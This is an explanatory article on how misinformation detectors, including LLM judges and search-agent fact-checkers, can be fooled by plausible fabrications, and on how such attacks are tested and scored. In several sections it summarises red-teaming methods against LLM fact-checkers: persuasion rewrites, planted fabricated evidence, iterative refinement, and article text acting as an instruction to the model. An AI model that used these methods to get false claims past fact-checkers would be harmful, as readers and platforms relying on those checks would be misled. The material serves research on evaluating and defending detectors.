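# Can misinformation detectors be fooled by plausible fabrications?

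## What misinformation detectors are and what they examine

A misinformation detector is an automatic system that judges whether a claim or an article is true or credible. Researchers build these systems because people can't check claims fast enough. A professional fact-checker may need hours or days for a single claim (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021, *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*). All the main designs can be fooled by plausible fabrications, which are false content made to match what readers or detectors expect of true content. How badly a detector is fooled depends on whether it examines the wording, a set of retrieved documents, or what a language model retained from its training. The strongest results come from laboratory tests on fixed collections of claims and articles, so they are better evidence of how detectors can fail than of how often they do.

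### One false claim, three designs

In an invented example, a news article reports that inspectors found lead in the drinking water of a town called Eastmere, and that the town therefore shut its only treatment plant in March. The plant did close in March, but for two days of maintenance, and the inspectors found no lead. The article is short and sober and quotes a named official.

A text classifier receives only the article. It turns the words into numbers, combines them using weights learned from articles that people have labelled, and outputs a label such as real or fake. The label depends on whether the article looks more like the real examples or the fake ones, not on any check of Eastmere's water. This design is reasonable, since Rashkin et al. (2017), in *Truth of Varying Shades*, compared real news with satire, hoaxes and propaganda and concluded that stylistic cues can help determine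 truthfulness. (A cue is any feature that a detector uses as a sign of truth or falsehood.) But if the Eastmere article reads like agency copy, those cues point to "real". Guo and colleagues write that systems that rely on surface patterns without considering the state of the world fail to identify well-presented misinformation.

An evidence-based fact-checker uses information from outside the article, usually in four steps. The first is claim detection, in which the system picks out the statements worth checking. A statement has to be checkable, which rules out opinions and private experiences (Guo and colleagues give the example "I woke up at 7 am today"). Many systems also require that it matter to the public. The sentence about lead meets both conditions, but the official's remark that the news is upsetting meets neither.

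The next step is evidence retrieval, in which the system searches a collection of documents, such as Wikipedia, a news archive or the open web, for passages that bear on the claim. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) describes an early and much-copied version that ranks documents by the words they share with the claim, giving rare words more weight, and then ranks the sentences in the top documents the same way. For Eastmere, such a search might return the water utility's notice about the maintenance, the inspectors' report, or another website's copy of the false article.

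In the third step, a model compares the claim with the retrieved passages and outputs a verdict of "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". If the passages include the inspectors' report, the model should output "refuted". If it has only the utility's notice, which confirms the closure but doesn't mention lead, "not enough information" is the sensible answer. If it has only the copied article, it will output "supported", as it was designed to do. Guo and colleagues explain that most fact-checkers assume their source is trustworthy and in effect define truth as agreement with whatever that source returns. They therefore prefer the labels "supported" and "refuted" to "true" and "false".

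Finally, the detector justifies its verdict with highlighted passages, a chain of logical steps or a written summary. This justification can be convincing without reflecting how the detector reached its verdict, so even a wrong verdict can come with a persuasive explanation.

Newer fact-checkers hand much of this work to a search agent, a large language model (LLM) that plans its own searches. An agent would split the Eastmere claim into sub-questions: whether the plant closed in March, whether it is the town's only plant, what the inspectors reported, and whether the closure had anything to do with their report. The agent searches for each answer separately and then combines them, so a true part of the claim is less likely to make a false part seem true. But the process can also go wrong in more places. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems*,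 warn that a bad split, a badly chosen tool or too much weight on one misleading part can lead to a wrong verdict even when the underlying model is capable.

An LLM judge is the simplest of the three to set up, because someone only has to give a large language model the article and ask whether it is true. Without web search, the model has only what it retained from its training text. If the events in Eastmere happened after that text was collected, it can rely on little beyond the article's wording and the general likelihood of lead in a town's water. Wei and colleagues describe LLM judges that rely on linguistic cues and rhetorical fluency, or that accept coherent but invalid reasoning. They also note that the model receives the article and the user's instructions as one stream of language, so text inside the article can act as an instruction. With web search, an LLM judge becomes a loose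 kind of evidence-based fact-checker, and the two designs are hard to tell apart in commercial products.

Research on fooling these systems studies different types separately. For example, *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2025) covers attacks on the claim, the evidence or both, but leaves out text classifiers because they do not search for evidence. A finding that one design resists attacks is therefore no reason to trust another.

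### What a detector learns from labelled examples

Text classifiers, and the verdict models inside many fact-checkers, learn from examples that people have labeled. During training, a program adjusts the model's weights to make its outputs match the labels as often as possible. This favors any feature that helps predict the labels, whether or not it has anything to do with truth.

GossipCop, a widely used collection of celebrity news, shows how easily an irrelevant feature can get into training data. Shu, Mahudeswaran and colleagues (2018), in *FakeNewsNet*, took its fake stories from a fact-checking website of the same name. The website mainly exposed false stories and had rated few as true, so for the real stories they collected articles from a single outlet, E! Online, and labelled all of them real. The fake stories came from about two hundred publishers. A classifier trained on this data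 could do very well by learning to recognise E! Online's house style. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on whether the claim is true is called a shortcut. Researchers have also found shortcuts in FEVER.

The published counts contain an even cruder one. Of the 16,817 real GossipCop articles, 16,767 came with an image. Of the 5,323 fake ones, only 1,650 did, perhaps because many of the original pages had gone and had to be recovered from archives. Suppose, then, that a detector ignored the text altogether and labelled an article "fake" whenever it had no image. Nobody has proposed such a detector, but its results follow by arithmetic from the counts that Shu and colleagues give:

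| | Labelled "fake" (no image) | Labelled "real" (image) |
|---|---|---|
| Fake articles | 3,673 | 1,650 |
| Real articles | 50 | 16,767 |

Four standard scores can be read off this table. Accuracy is the share of all articles with the correct label, here (3,673 + 16,767) / 22,140, or 92%. Precision is the share of articles labelled fake that really are fake: 3,673 / 3,723, or 99%. Recall is the share of fake articles that the detector catches: 3,673 / 5,323, or 69%. F1 combines precision and recall in one number,

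F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which gives 0.81 here and which drops towards zero if either of the two does. Many papers report macro F1, for which one computes F1 for each label in turn and takes the average. For the image rule that comes to 0.88.

Accuracy is misleading when one class of articles is much larger than the other. Labelling every GossipCop article "real" gives 76% accuracy but zero recall for fake articles. A more serious problem is that a rule that ignores the text entirely scores fairly well on all four measures. These measures describe performance on articles like those in the collection, which nobody altered to fool the rule. Tests that use deliberately altered articles also need the attack success rate, which is the percentage of items the detector gets wrong after alteration, out of those it first judged correctly.

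### The test collections

Most published results rest on a handful of collections:

- FEVER holds 185,445 short claims, which annotators wrote by extracting facts from Wikipedia and often altering them. Each carries one of the three labels supported, refuted or not enough information.
- FEVEROUS, from Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *FEVEROUS*, holds 87,026 longer claims whose evidence may sit in Wikipedia's tables as well as its sentences.
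- PolitiFact, the political half of FakeNewsNet, holds 432 fake and 624 real articles and takes its labels from the fact-checking website PolitiFact.
- GossipCop is the entertainment half of FakeNewsNet.
- LUN (Labeled Unreliable News) comes from the work of Rashkin et al. and sets real news beside satire, hoaxes and propaganda.
- RAWFC and LIAR-RAW, from Yang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *A Coarse-to-fine Cascaded Evidence-Distillation Neural Network for Explainable Fake News Detection*, hold 2,012 claims from the website Snopes and 12,590 from PolitiFact. Each claim comes with up to 30 raw reports from the web, some of them unreliable.

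The labels depend partly on convention. FEVER's annotators were told to label the claim "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough information" when the evidence was a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer, because people can hold two citizenships. In FEVEROUS, the same claim counts as refuted because a reader would feel misled by it.

Detectors do poorly on several of these collections even when nobody is trying to fool them. The first FEVER system chose the right label for 51% of claims, where guessing would give 33%. When Thorne and colleagues also required the right evidence, the figure fell to 32%, so for roughly a fifth of all claims the system chose the right label without the right evidence. On RAWFC, which has three labels, Yang and colleagues report a macro F1 of 0.40 for a neural network that used word sequences and no outside resources. That is not far above guessing, which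 suggests that the wording of a real-world claim is a weak guide to whether it is true.

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides the fullest figures for LLM judges. The researchers gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already checked and asked them to choose one of its six verdicts or "not enough information" for each. Without outside information, standard models reached a macro F1 of only about 0.1 to 0.3, and models with a built-in reasoning mode did little better. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 but lowered the scores of Google's Gemini models. When the researchers supplied summaries of PolitiFact's own articles, the best model reached 0.90.

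That last figure measures how well a model uses an existing fact-check, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. A new fabrication has no fact-check to use. The gain from web search may also depend on existing fact-checks, since GPT-4o with search linked to the PolitiFact article on the claim in 46% of its answers. The low figures may understate what models can do, because choosing among six ratings is much harder than choosing between true and false. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-3 was nearly 70% accurate at the simpler task. The models tested also date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may well do better from memory.

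### Machine-written, credible-sounding or true

Products and papers that promise to detect "fake news" may be assessing whether a machine wrote the text, whether it has the style of credible reporting, or whether it is true. A text can easily have one of these properties without the others. Eastmere's water utility might use a language model to draft an accurate notice. A resident's furious, misspelt post about the maintenance could also be accurate, though it would score badly on style. The article about lead sounds credible but is false, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals*, also distinguish credibility from truth. They treat credibility as the broader notion, note that content that lacks it need not be false, and count machine authorship as just one of many credibility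 signals.

In *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) compared how well a detector could identify machine-written text and false text. Their detector was built on Grover, a language model trained on news. They first tested whether it could distinguish purely human-written articles from articles to which a language model had added a single sentence. It reached an F1 of 0.94 after training on examples from the same source, but only 0.28 without that training. Next, they used Grover to write additions to CNN articles, had annotators label the additions true or false, and tested whether the detector could separate the two groups. Its accuracy was 71%, against 51% for always choosing the larger group. Part of that gain came from length, because an addition counted as false if it contained one false statement, so false additions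 tended to be longer. On short false additions, accuracy fell to 62%. In another test, they reversed the meaning of two statements in articles from *The New York Times* by adding one negation and removing another. The detector scored 53%, barely above the 50% expected from random guessing.

The language models in these experiments are old, but the reason for the failure does not depend on their age. The same model wrote the true and the false additions, so a detector could find little difference in style between them. Schuster and colleagues also asked two volunteers to sort true additions from false, using about a hundred examples. The one who had only the text reached an F1 of 0.68, slightly below the detector's 0.71. The other, who could consult outside sources, reached 0.84. Two people are a very small sample, but the gap is what one would expect if the missing information lay outside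 the text.

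## Why a realistic appearance is weak evidence against a deceiver

The volunteer who could look things up did better because a deceiver controls everything inside the text, including its tone, details and layout. These features can still be evidence of truth, and in ordinary news they often are. But how much evidence they give depends on how often they appear in true articles compared with false ones, and deceivers can make them more common in false ones.

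### How much a cue is worth

Suppose four in five articles on a platform are true, and a professional style (correct spelling, a neutral tone, named sources) appears in 90% of the true articles and 30% of the false ones. Out of 1,000 articles, 720 true ones and 60 false ones have this style. A randomly chosen article with this style therefore has a 92.3% chance (720 in 780) of being true.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of odds. Before considering the style, the odds that an article is true are 4 to 1. Taking the style into account multiplies them by 0.90 / 0.30 = 3, giving 12 to 1. This multiplier, the likelihood ratio, is the frequency of the cue in true articles divided by its frequency in false ones. The cue is evidence of truth if the ratio is above 1, evidence of falsehood if it is below 1, and no evidence at all if it is exactly 1.

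Now suppose that deceivers learn to write better and 85% of false articles have the style. True articles stay as they were.

| Per 1,000 articles | Professional style | Plain style |
|---|---|---|
| True articles | 720 | 80 |
| False articles, before | 60 | 140 |
| False articles, after | 170 | 30 |

An article with the style is now true with probability 720 / 890, or 80.9%. Since 80% of all articles are true, the style is almost worthless as evidence. If deceivers used it in 95% of their articles, it would be slight evidence that an article is false.

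A detector trained on the earlier articles still multiplies the odds that a styled article is true by 3 and reports a 92.3% probability. At that rate, about 68 of the 890 styled articles would be false, but 170 are. The detector's scores don't reflect this. The only visible change is that the share of styled articles has risen from 78% to 89%, which the platform's staff could easily attribute to better writing.

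The old detector also hurts honest people who write plainly, because it now underestimates how likely their articles are to be true. It gives a plain article a 36% chance of being true, which was right before the change (80 out of 220), but the correct figure is now 73% (80 out of 110). If the detector labels every styled article true and every plain one false, its accuracy drops from 86% to 75%, which is worse than calling everything true. Retraining on new articles would correct the reported probabilities, but it wouldn't restore the evidence that style used to provide.

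In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues built an early mathematical model of this problem and tested it on email spam. In their model, too, the adversary alters only the malicious items and doesn't change the proportion of malicious to innocent ones. They point out that methods for data that drift over time don't solve the problem, because those methods don't account for drift that the classifier itself causes.

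### A limit for any rule that sees only the text

A detector can of course use many cues at once, and a better one might find cues that deceivers have overlooked. But there is a limit to what any rule can get from the text, however clever it is. The limit depends on the total variation distance between true and false texts. Carnegie Mellon University's *Lecture Notes 27* define this distance as the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. If T(S) is the share of true texts that fall in a set S, and F(S) is the share of false texts that do, then

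TV = the maximum over all sets S of |F(S) − T(S)|.

The distance is 0 if every possible text is equally common among true and false texts, and 1 if no text could belong to both groups.

The proof is short, and Tulsiani (2025), in *Information and Coding Theory*, gives a version of it. Any rule that reads a text and either flags it as false or lets it pass has some set A of texts that it flags. Its hit rate, or recall for false texts, is F(A). Its false-alarm rate, the share of true texts it flags, is T(A). Since A is one of the sets over which the maximum runs,

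hit rate − false-alarm rate = F(A) − T(A) ≤ TV.

A rule that involves chance is a mixture of rules that don't, so it can't do better than the best of them. The best rule flags exactly those texts that are more common among false texts than among true ones, and it reaches the limit.

If the rule uses only style, the distance in the example is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 before deceivers adapt. Flagging every plain article achieves this distance, with a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. After deceivers adapt, the distance is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and the same rule catches 15% of false articles with the same false-alarm rate. If half the articles are false, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − TV) / 2, where TV is the distance, so it rises from 20% to 47.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

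The limit also applies to an LLM judge without web search. The model's stored knowledge can help it choose a better set A, for instance by recognising a hoax from its training text, but it can't increase the distance between the two groups of texts.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) applies the same reasoning to detecting machine-written text and notes that the result holds for any two distributions of text. Catching 90% of one kind with false alarms on 1% of the other therefore requires a distance of at least 0.89 between them. The paper also estimates that the distance between human text and the output of GPT-2, an early language model, shrinks as the model gets larger. That finding is about authorship and doesn't show that true and false news are getting closer. The paper acknowledges that estimating the distance from a finite sample is extremely hard, so nobody can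 simply look up the limit for real news.

The limit is much looser when a detector can judge many texts from one source. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) shows that if two distributions differ at all, the distance between samples from them approaches 1 exponentially fast as the samples grow. Suppose one source publishes only true articles and another only false ones, with the adapted style frequencies of 90% and 85%. The distance between them is 0.05 for a single article but about 0.55 for a hundred, if each article's style is independent of the others. A deceiver can avoid this by changing names often or by publishing a few false articles among many true ones.

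### When a deceiver will bother to fake a cue

The deceivers in the example improved their style because it was worth the effort. Dalvi and colleagues model this as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Each change to an item carries a penalty, and getting a malicious item past the classifier has a value. The adversary looks for the changes with the smallest total penalty that would get the item through, and makes them only if that penalty is less than the value of getting through. A spammer, for example, won't change an advertisement so much that it no longer sells anything.

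The test used 2,412 legitimate emails and 481 spam emails from a linguistics mailing list. A standard filter, trained without accounting for an adversary, missed 94 of the spam emails. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each spam email, the filter missed all 481. A second filter took the spammer's strategy into account. For each incoming email, it worked out which spam emails a rational spammer would have turned into that one and added up their probabilities. It missed 93 spam emails and raised no false alarms.

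The defence was weaker when the simulated spammer replaced words with synonyms. This is closer to what someone writing a false article would do, because the article has to keep its meaning. The standard filter missed 408 emails, and the filter that anticipated the spammer missed 164.

Even these results overstate how well a defender would do, because each side in the model knows the other's costs and methods. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, call it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the classifier perfectly. An attacker who knows less should do less damage, but a defender who misjudges the attacker also loses some of the benefit of planning ahead. When Dalvi and colleagues let the word-adding game run for many rounds, it never settled. Words that made an email look innocent became suspicious once spammers used them, so spammers dropped them, and the words looked innocent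 again.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from a different example, school admissions. The number of books in a household is a good predictor of a child's success at school, so a school might want to use it to choose students. But parents who find out can fill the attic with books that nobody reads. In the paper's version of the game, the Jury publishes a classifier, and the Contestant sees it and can then change their features, which lowers their payoff. Acceptance is worth 1 and rejection −1, so a Contestant who would otherwise be rejected will make any change that gets them accepted and lowers their payoff by less than 2.

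The Jury's best response is often to raise its threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the school wants families with at least 100 books, and that any family would buy up to 40 more to get a place. The school should then ask for 140. A family with 100 books can reach that number, while a family with 99 would have to buy 41 and won't bother. The school again admits the right children, but many of their parents have had to buy books they didn't need. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) cites several studies finding that making a classifier harder to game can increase this burden on the people it classifies, and can also increase unfairness. A small newspaper with a true story and no legal department would face a similar burden if detectors required extensive documentation.

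Hardt and colleagues also prove that if the cost of changing each feature is proportional to the size of the change, the Jury can do no better than to weight each feature by its cost per unit of change. The Jury then needs the training data only to set the threshold. However, a feature that is costly to change may have nothing to do with the right answer. A cue is useful against a deceiver only if it is associated with truth and faking it costs more than the deception is worth.

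The researchers tested the approach on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of which were spam. They scored each change by how difficult or self-defeating it would be for a spammer. Changing the number of words scored low, and changing the number of followers scored high. Removing a web address also scored high, because a spam message without its link may have no purpose. The resulting classifier beat a standard one even with a small amount of gaming and with errors in the scores. Combining the two classifiers often gave a better balance between accuracy and resistance to gaming. But the researchers calculated how spammers would respond instead of observing them, and they describe their scores as rather arbitrary.

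Finding the best classifier is also much harder when costs don't have such a simple form. Hardt and colleagues show that even getting close to the best one is then computationally intractable in general, under standard assumptions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding even a locally optimal classifier is hard.

Keeping the detector secret would be simpler, but Hardt and colleagues don't consider it a robust defence, because details leak and outsiders can learn from the decisions they observe. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) make the same point about misinformation in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, where they argue that someone who writes a false article has the motive and the opportunity to experiment with a platform's filter.

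### Cheap and costly cues

Tone, detail and layout are all easy to fake. A language model can write sober prose as easily as angry prose, and adding a date, a street name and an official's job title takes no extra effort. A convincing website takes some work to build, but its owner can then use it for thousands of articles, so the work per article is close to nothing.

A matching public record is usually much harder to fake than a realistic appearance. To support the Eastmere story, a deceiver would have to get a report of lead in the water into the inspectors' own register, by breaking into it or corrupting someone who maintains it. Separate witnesses are also hard to fake, because the deceiver has to find several people willing to lie, and each of them has to keep to the story when a reporter asks about something it doesn't cover.

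These cues are hard to fake only if the detector checks them. An article can cite report number 4471 from the water inspectors, and inventing that number is as easy as inventing a street name. The citation becomes hard to fake when the detector looks for report 4471 in the register. Similarly, "three residents confirmed the smell" is easy to invent unless someone contacts the residents. A text classifier that has learned to rate articles with many citations as more credible is therefore relying on a cue that is easy to fake, even though checking those citations would provide one that is hard to fake.

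The effort a deceiver will put into a fabrication also depends on what they stand to gain. Forging a document may be far too much trouble for a celebrity rumour that earns a few dollars from advertising, but well worth it for someone who wants to move a share price or an election. A check that is good enough for celebrity rumours can therefore be inadequate for claims about companies or candidates.

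### Choosing a falsehood that people already expect

Besides copying the form of true reports, a deceiver can choose a falsehood that fits what people already believe. The Eastmere article is an example of both. Its prose is like agency copy, and its claim is easy to believe because lead in drinking water is a familiar problem and the plant really did close. The claim would still be plausible without that style.

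An LLM judge without search is especially vulnerable to this because it has little to go on except how likely the claim sounds. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that before considering style, the judge gives the false lead story a 30% chance of being true. It gives only a 1% chance to a true story from the neighbouring town of Westmere, where the treatment plant closed because freshwater jellyfish had clogged its intake. Both articles have a professional style, so the judge multiplies the odds of each by 3. The false story rises to 56% and the true one to 3%.

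The judge's arithmetic is correct, and if its starting figures match how often such claims are true, it will be right on average. But a deceiver can search through any number of possible lies for one that sounds likely, while the Westmere reporter has to mention the jellyfish because they are what happened. As more deceivers do this, familiar-sounding claims are less often true, so the judge's starting figures become outdated, just as the old likelihood ratio for style did.

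Being stricter about implausible claims means rejecting more surprising truths. Out of 1,000 claims that each have a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true. A judge that rejects all 1,000 will be about 99% accurate, but it will miss those ten truths, some of which may be important news.

To be believed, a surprising truth needs evidence that a deceiver would find hard to produce. Raising the jellyfish story from 1% to an even chance takes a combined likelihood ratio of 99, which two witnesses might provide but good prose cannot. If each witness is ten times as likely to report jellyfish when there were jellyfish as when there weren't, their reports together multiply the odds by 100. This holds only if the reports are independent, meaning that each witness gathered the information separately. If the second witness only repeats the first, the ratio stays at 10 and the story's probability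 rises to about 9%.

### Facts that contradict the fabrication

A false article, however polished, has to contradict some fact, which is the main reason to prefer detectors that look things up. The lead story, for example, contradicts the inspectors' findings. Adding detail makes it harder to deceive these detectors, because every name and date is another claim that could turn out to be wrong. Details that make a text classifier more likely to accept an article can therefore help an evidence-based fact-checker identify it as false.

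Looking things up also means that the total variation limit applies to the article together with the retrieved documents. These combinations can be much further apart than the articles alone. The true and false articles about Eastmere might be almost indistinguishable on their own, but they are easy to tell apart when combined with the inspectors' report.

But the detector has to be able to find the fact. A text classifier can't use it at all, and a fact-checker can't either if the inspectors publish their report a month later or on a website that its search doesn't cover. There may be no record anywhere that contradicts a claim about an invented person.

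The absence of a record can help. If the inspectors always post a notice when they find lead, the lack of one is good evidence that they found none, but only if the detector's collection would have included such a notice. Otherwise the correct verdict is "not enough information", and someone still has to decide whether to let the article through.

### Misinformation that nobody tuned against a detector

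Another fair objection is that most people who spread falsehoods aren't trying to beat a detector. Many don't write well, and some want to make readers angry. Przybyła and colleagues observe that the non-credible examples in their collections are often about politically charged topics and written to provoke an emotional reaction. Srba and colleagues describe a study by Grieve and Woodfield of Jayson Blair, a *New York Times* reporter who invented news. His false articles were less dense with information and less confident in tone than real ones. One reporter's work is thin evidence for a general rule, but it suggests that having no facts to report can affect how someone writes.

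A sober tone may also cost some deceivers more than it seems to. Hardt and colleagues count lost revenue as part of the cost of a change, and a website that attracts readers with outrage could lose most of them if it wrote like a news agency. For that kind of site, tone might remain a useful cue for years.

Cues therefore keep some value in ordinary use. In the invented example, if one in ten of the deceivers who write plainly adopted the professional style, the share of false articles written in that style would rise from 30% to 37%. An article in that style would still have a 90.7% chance of being true, close to the 92.3% that the old detector reports.

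There are two reasons not to rely on a realistic appearance for long. Deceivers can weaken a detector without knowing about it, because anyone who wants to convince human readers has a reason to copy the style of reliable news. And once a platform starts to remove articles on the basis of a cue, deceivers have a new reason to fake that cue. The first to do this will probably be those with the most to gain, so a detector can keep good average accuracy while missing the deceptions that matter most.

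## Setting up and scoring a test of a detector

To learn whether a detector misses the deceptions that matter most, a tester has to alter items and see how the detector judges them. The result depends heavily on what the tester lets the imagined deceiver change, how many tries the deceiver gets, and what counts as a success.

### What the deceiver controls

In the Eastmere case, the deceiver might be able to write only the article. A more capable deceiver could also plant a forged inspectors' notice in the archive that a fact-checker searches. A detector could do well against the first and badly against the second, so whoever designs the test has to specify which one it simulates.

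Liu and colleagues sort the published attacks on evidence-based fact-checkers in this way. A claim attack rewrites the claim or invents a new one and leaves the documents alone. An evidence attack adds, alters or hides documents and leaves the claim alone. A pair attack creates a new claim together with its evidence, mainly to expose shortcuts that the fact-checker learned in training. The survey, from September 2025, counts 53 attacks and looks for a published defence against each:

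| What the attack changes | Attacks | With a matching defence |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | 38 | 10 |
| Evidence | 13 | 2 |
| Both, as a pair | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 53 | 13 |

The totals are only a rough guide to the danger. Seventeen of the 38 claim attacks come from one benchmark, FactEval, and most of those are small edits such as a doubled letter or "don't" for "do not". Each counts as one attack, and so does Fact2Fiction, which writes false documents to answer every sub-question that a search agent generates. The survey also uses "matching defence" loosely. It credits a method called CLEVER with three of the 13, although CLEVER corrects for shortcuts in FEVER and doesn't directly address any of the three attacks. CLEVER raised accuracy on the altered claims by about 10 points.

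The count doesn't show that three-quarters of all known ways to fool a detector have no defence, because it leaves out text classifiers, attacks that use images or video, and everything published since. Liu and colleagues looked for defences in highly cited work from the previous five years, so they may have missed newer or lesser-known ones. In July 2026, Wei and colleagues listed several defences for detectors that judge an article's content, such as training the detector on false articles rewritten in other styles so that it relies less on tone.

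A claim attack can also work at two points. The new wording may stop the search from finding the right document, or it may cause the verdict model to misread a document that the search found. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which one search system found 90% of the correct documents for the original FEVER claims, but 72.2% after the claims were rewritten in chatty language. To separate the two effects, a tester can give the verdict model the correct evidence directly and test the search on its own. A detector that passes when given the correct evidence may still fail in use, when it has to find that evidence itself.

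### What the deceiver knows and how many tries they get

Researchers call a test white-box if the attacker can see the detector's internal workings and black-box if the attacker sees only its outputs. Przybyła and colleagues consider both unrealistic for a social network's filter and use a "grey-box" setting in BODEGA, their framework for testing text classifiers. Their attacker knows the general type of model, has its training data, and can get the classifier's label and confidence score for any text. BODEGA doesn't limit these queries but records how many the attacker makes.

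This gives the attacker more help than a real one would usually get, as Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge, because platforms reveal almost nothing about their filters. But an attacker who has the training data could train a copy of the detector and practise on that.

Counting the queries an attack needs shows whether it would be practical. *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6* (Przybyła, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest in which six teams used BODEGA to attack three classifiers. On one task, two teams got almost the same score against the same classifier, but one used 593 queries per item and the other 96. On another task, a team used more than 15,000 queries per item. A platform that limits how often an account can submit near-copies of a text would probably stop the last attack, but might not stop one that needs 96 queries.

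Even without querying the detector, a deceiver can write several versions of the same falsehood. In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026) rewrote each claim with 15 persuasion techniques and simulated two attackers. The "blind" attacker picks a technique at random, while the "oracle" attacker sees the detector's scores and picks the version that does the most damage. Accuracy fell much further against the oracle than against the blind attacker.

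Suppose each of 15 versions has an 18% chance of fooling the detector, independently of the others. The chance that none of them fools it is 0.82^15, or about 5%, so at least one succeeds about 95% of the time. The detector's reported failure rate could therefore be 18% if the test scores each version separately, or about 95% if it counts a failure whenever at least one of the 15 fools the detector.

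Versions of the same claim don't succeed or fail independently, because they all make that claim to the same detector. If the detector has good evidence against the claim, most versions will probably fail, and if it has little information on the subject, many may succeed. Suppose each version has a 6% chance of fooling the detector for half the claims and a 30% chance for the other half. The average is 18%, but the chance that at least one of 15 independent versions succeeds is 60% for the first half and over 99% for the second, or 80% overall. In the extreme case, where all versions of a claim succeed or all fail, the overall chance stays at 18% however many versions are tried. A tester therefore has to measure how often at least one version succeeds, because the average isn't enough to calculate it.

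The random figure is a fair estimate for someone who rewrites a story once and never checks it against the detector. The worst-case figure is an upper limit for that set of versions. A deceiver who can't query the detector might still come close to the worst-case figure by posting all 15 versions, if only one needs to get through.

Refining a fabrication over several rounds also helps the deceiver, though each round tends to add less. In *The Facade of Truth* (2026), GPT-5 judged false claims alongside fabricated evidence. Its accuracy on the hardest claims was 39% after one round of refinement, 26% after three and 25% after five.

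### Whether the altered item still deserves its label

Altering an article can change the correct answer. If someone rewrites the Eastmere article to say that residents had worried about lead, the article may now be true, and a detector would be right to accept it. If the new version says only that there were "questions about the water", it may be too vague to check. Replacing lead with arsenic leaves the article false but changes the false claim.

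*AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the success rate of rewritten claims falls when only rewrites that keep the original falsehood count. Two language models each rewrote 400 false claims from FEVER in five ways, while the evidence stayed the same. One claim dated the film *Reign Over Me* to 2010, but the year in the evidence was 2007. A rewrite by the smaller model, Mistral-7B, fooled the fact-checker but gave the year as 2007, so it no longer made the false claim. In the worst case, where the rewriting model removed or weakened details, the rewrites succeeded for 294 of 375 claims (78.40%) by the usual count, but for only one (0.27%) when they had to keep the original falsehood.

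The most reliable check is to ask people. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking whether a change preserves the meaning rather than whether the sentences are similar, because people may call two sentences "similar" when they differ by only a few words, even if those words change the meaning. Leite and colleagues used a stricter method, giving annotators 690 rewritten claims with the correct evidence but without the original claims, so that the originals couldn't influence the verdicts. They then dropped the 8 of their 23 techniques for which no more than 80% of the rewrites kept their label.

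Among the 15 retained techniques, fewer than 1.5% of rewrites changed from true to false or the reverse. But the 80% cut-off would allow almost a fifth of a technique's rewrites to lose their label in other ways, presumably by becoming too vague to judge. This matters most for the oracle attacker, because its search for the most damaging version will tend to select invalid rewrites. A rewrite that has become vague or true can easily change a detector's verdict.

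Because human checks are slow, many tests use a program to score how similar the original and altered texts are. These scores can be too low or too high. Leite and colleagues describe a false claim that was rewritten as a slogan and remained false, but scored only 0.45 on BERTScore, a common similarity measure. A strict similarity threshold would have excluded this valid item. In BODEGA, an attack changed "1986" to "1987" in a correct claim about the release of *Hannah and Her Sisters*. The item ranked among the best attacks because the texts were almost identical, even though the change made the claim false. If the classifier had labeled the original as true, changing its label was correct.

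That item came from a manual check of the 20 highest-scoring alterations in each of BODEGA's four tasks. Of these 80 items, 66 (82.5%) kept enough of their meaning for the original label to still apply. Thirteen of the other 14 came from two tasks, fact-checking and rumour detection.

The 2024 contest gave a more worrying result. The organisers took 100 successful alterations from each team's fact-checking entry, and two people compared each one with the original. The two teams with the highest overall BODEGA scores had kept the meaning in only 11% and 7% of these items. The lowest-ranked team, which mainly replaced letters with lookalike characters, had kept it in 99%. This sample covers only fact-checking, where changing one date or name can reverse the answer, so the mismatch between score and preserved meaning may be smaller for long articles. The judgements were also difficult, and agreement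 between the first two annotators was 0.52 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

Cen and colleagues offer a partly automatic alternative. Their program splits the original claim into small statements, including details such as dates and quantities, and accepts a rewrite only if each one follows from the rewrite. Its verdicts matched those of human judges on 87.5% of 400 pairs. But the judges rejected about 19% of the rewrites it accepted, so it is better for narrowing down what people check than for replacing them.

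### Counting the successes

The formula for the attack success rate is:

attack success rate = items judged correctly before and wrongly after / items judged correctly before.

Suppose a tester alters 100 false and 100 true articles, with these invented results:

| | Articles | Judged correctly before | Of those, misjudged after |
|---|---|---|---|
| False articles | 100 | 80 | 36 |
| True articles | 100 | 90 | 9 |

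The overall rate is 45 / 170, or 26%, but it differs greatly between the two kinds of error. The rate for false articles that pass as true, which Leite and colleagues call evasion, is 36 / 80, or 45%. The rate for true articles that the detector rejects, which they call sabotage, is 9 / 90, or 10%. A platform worried about hoaxes needs to know the evasion rate, and a newspaper whose reports might disappear from that platform needs to know the sabotage rate.

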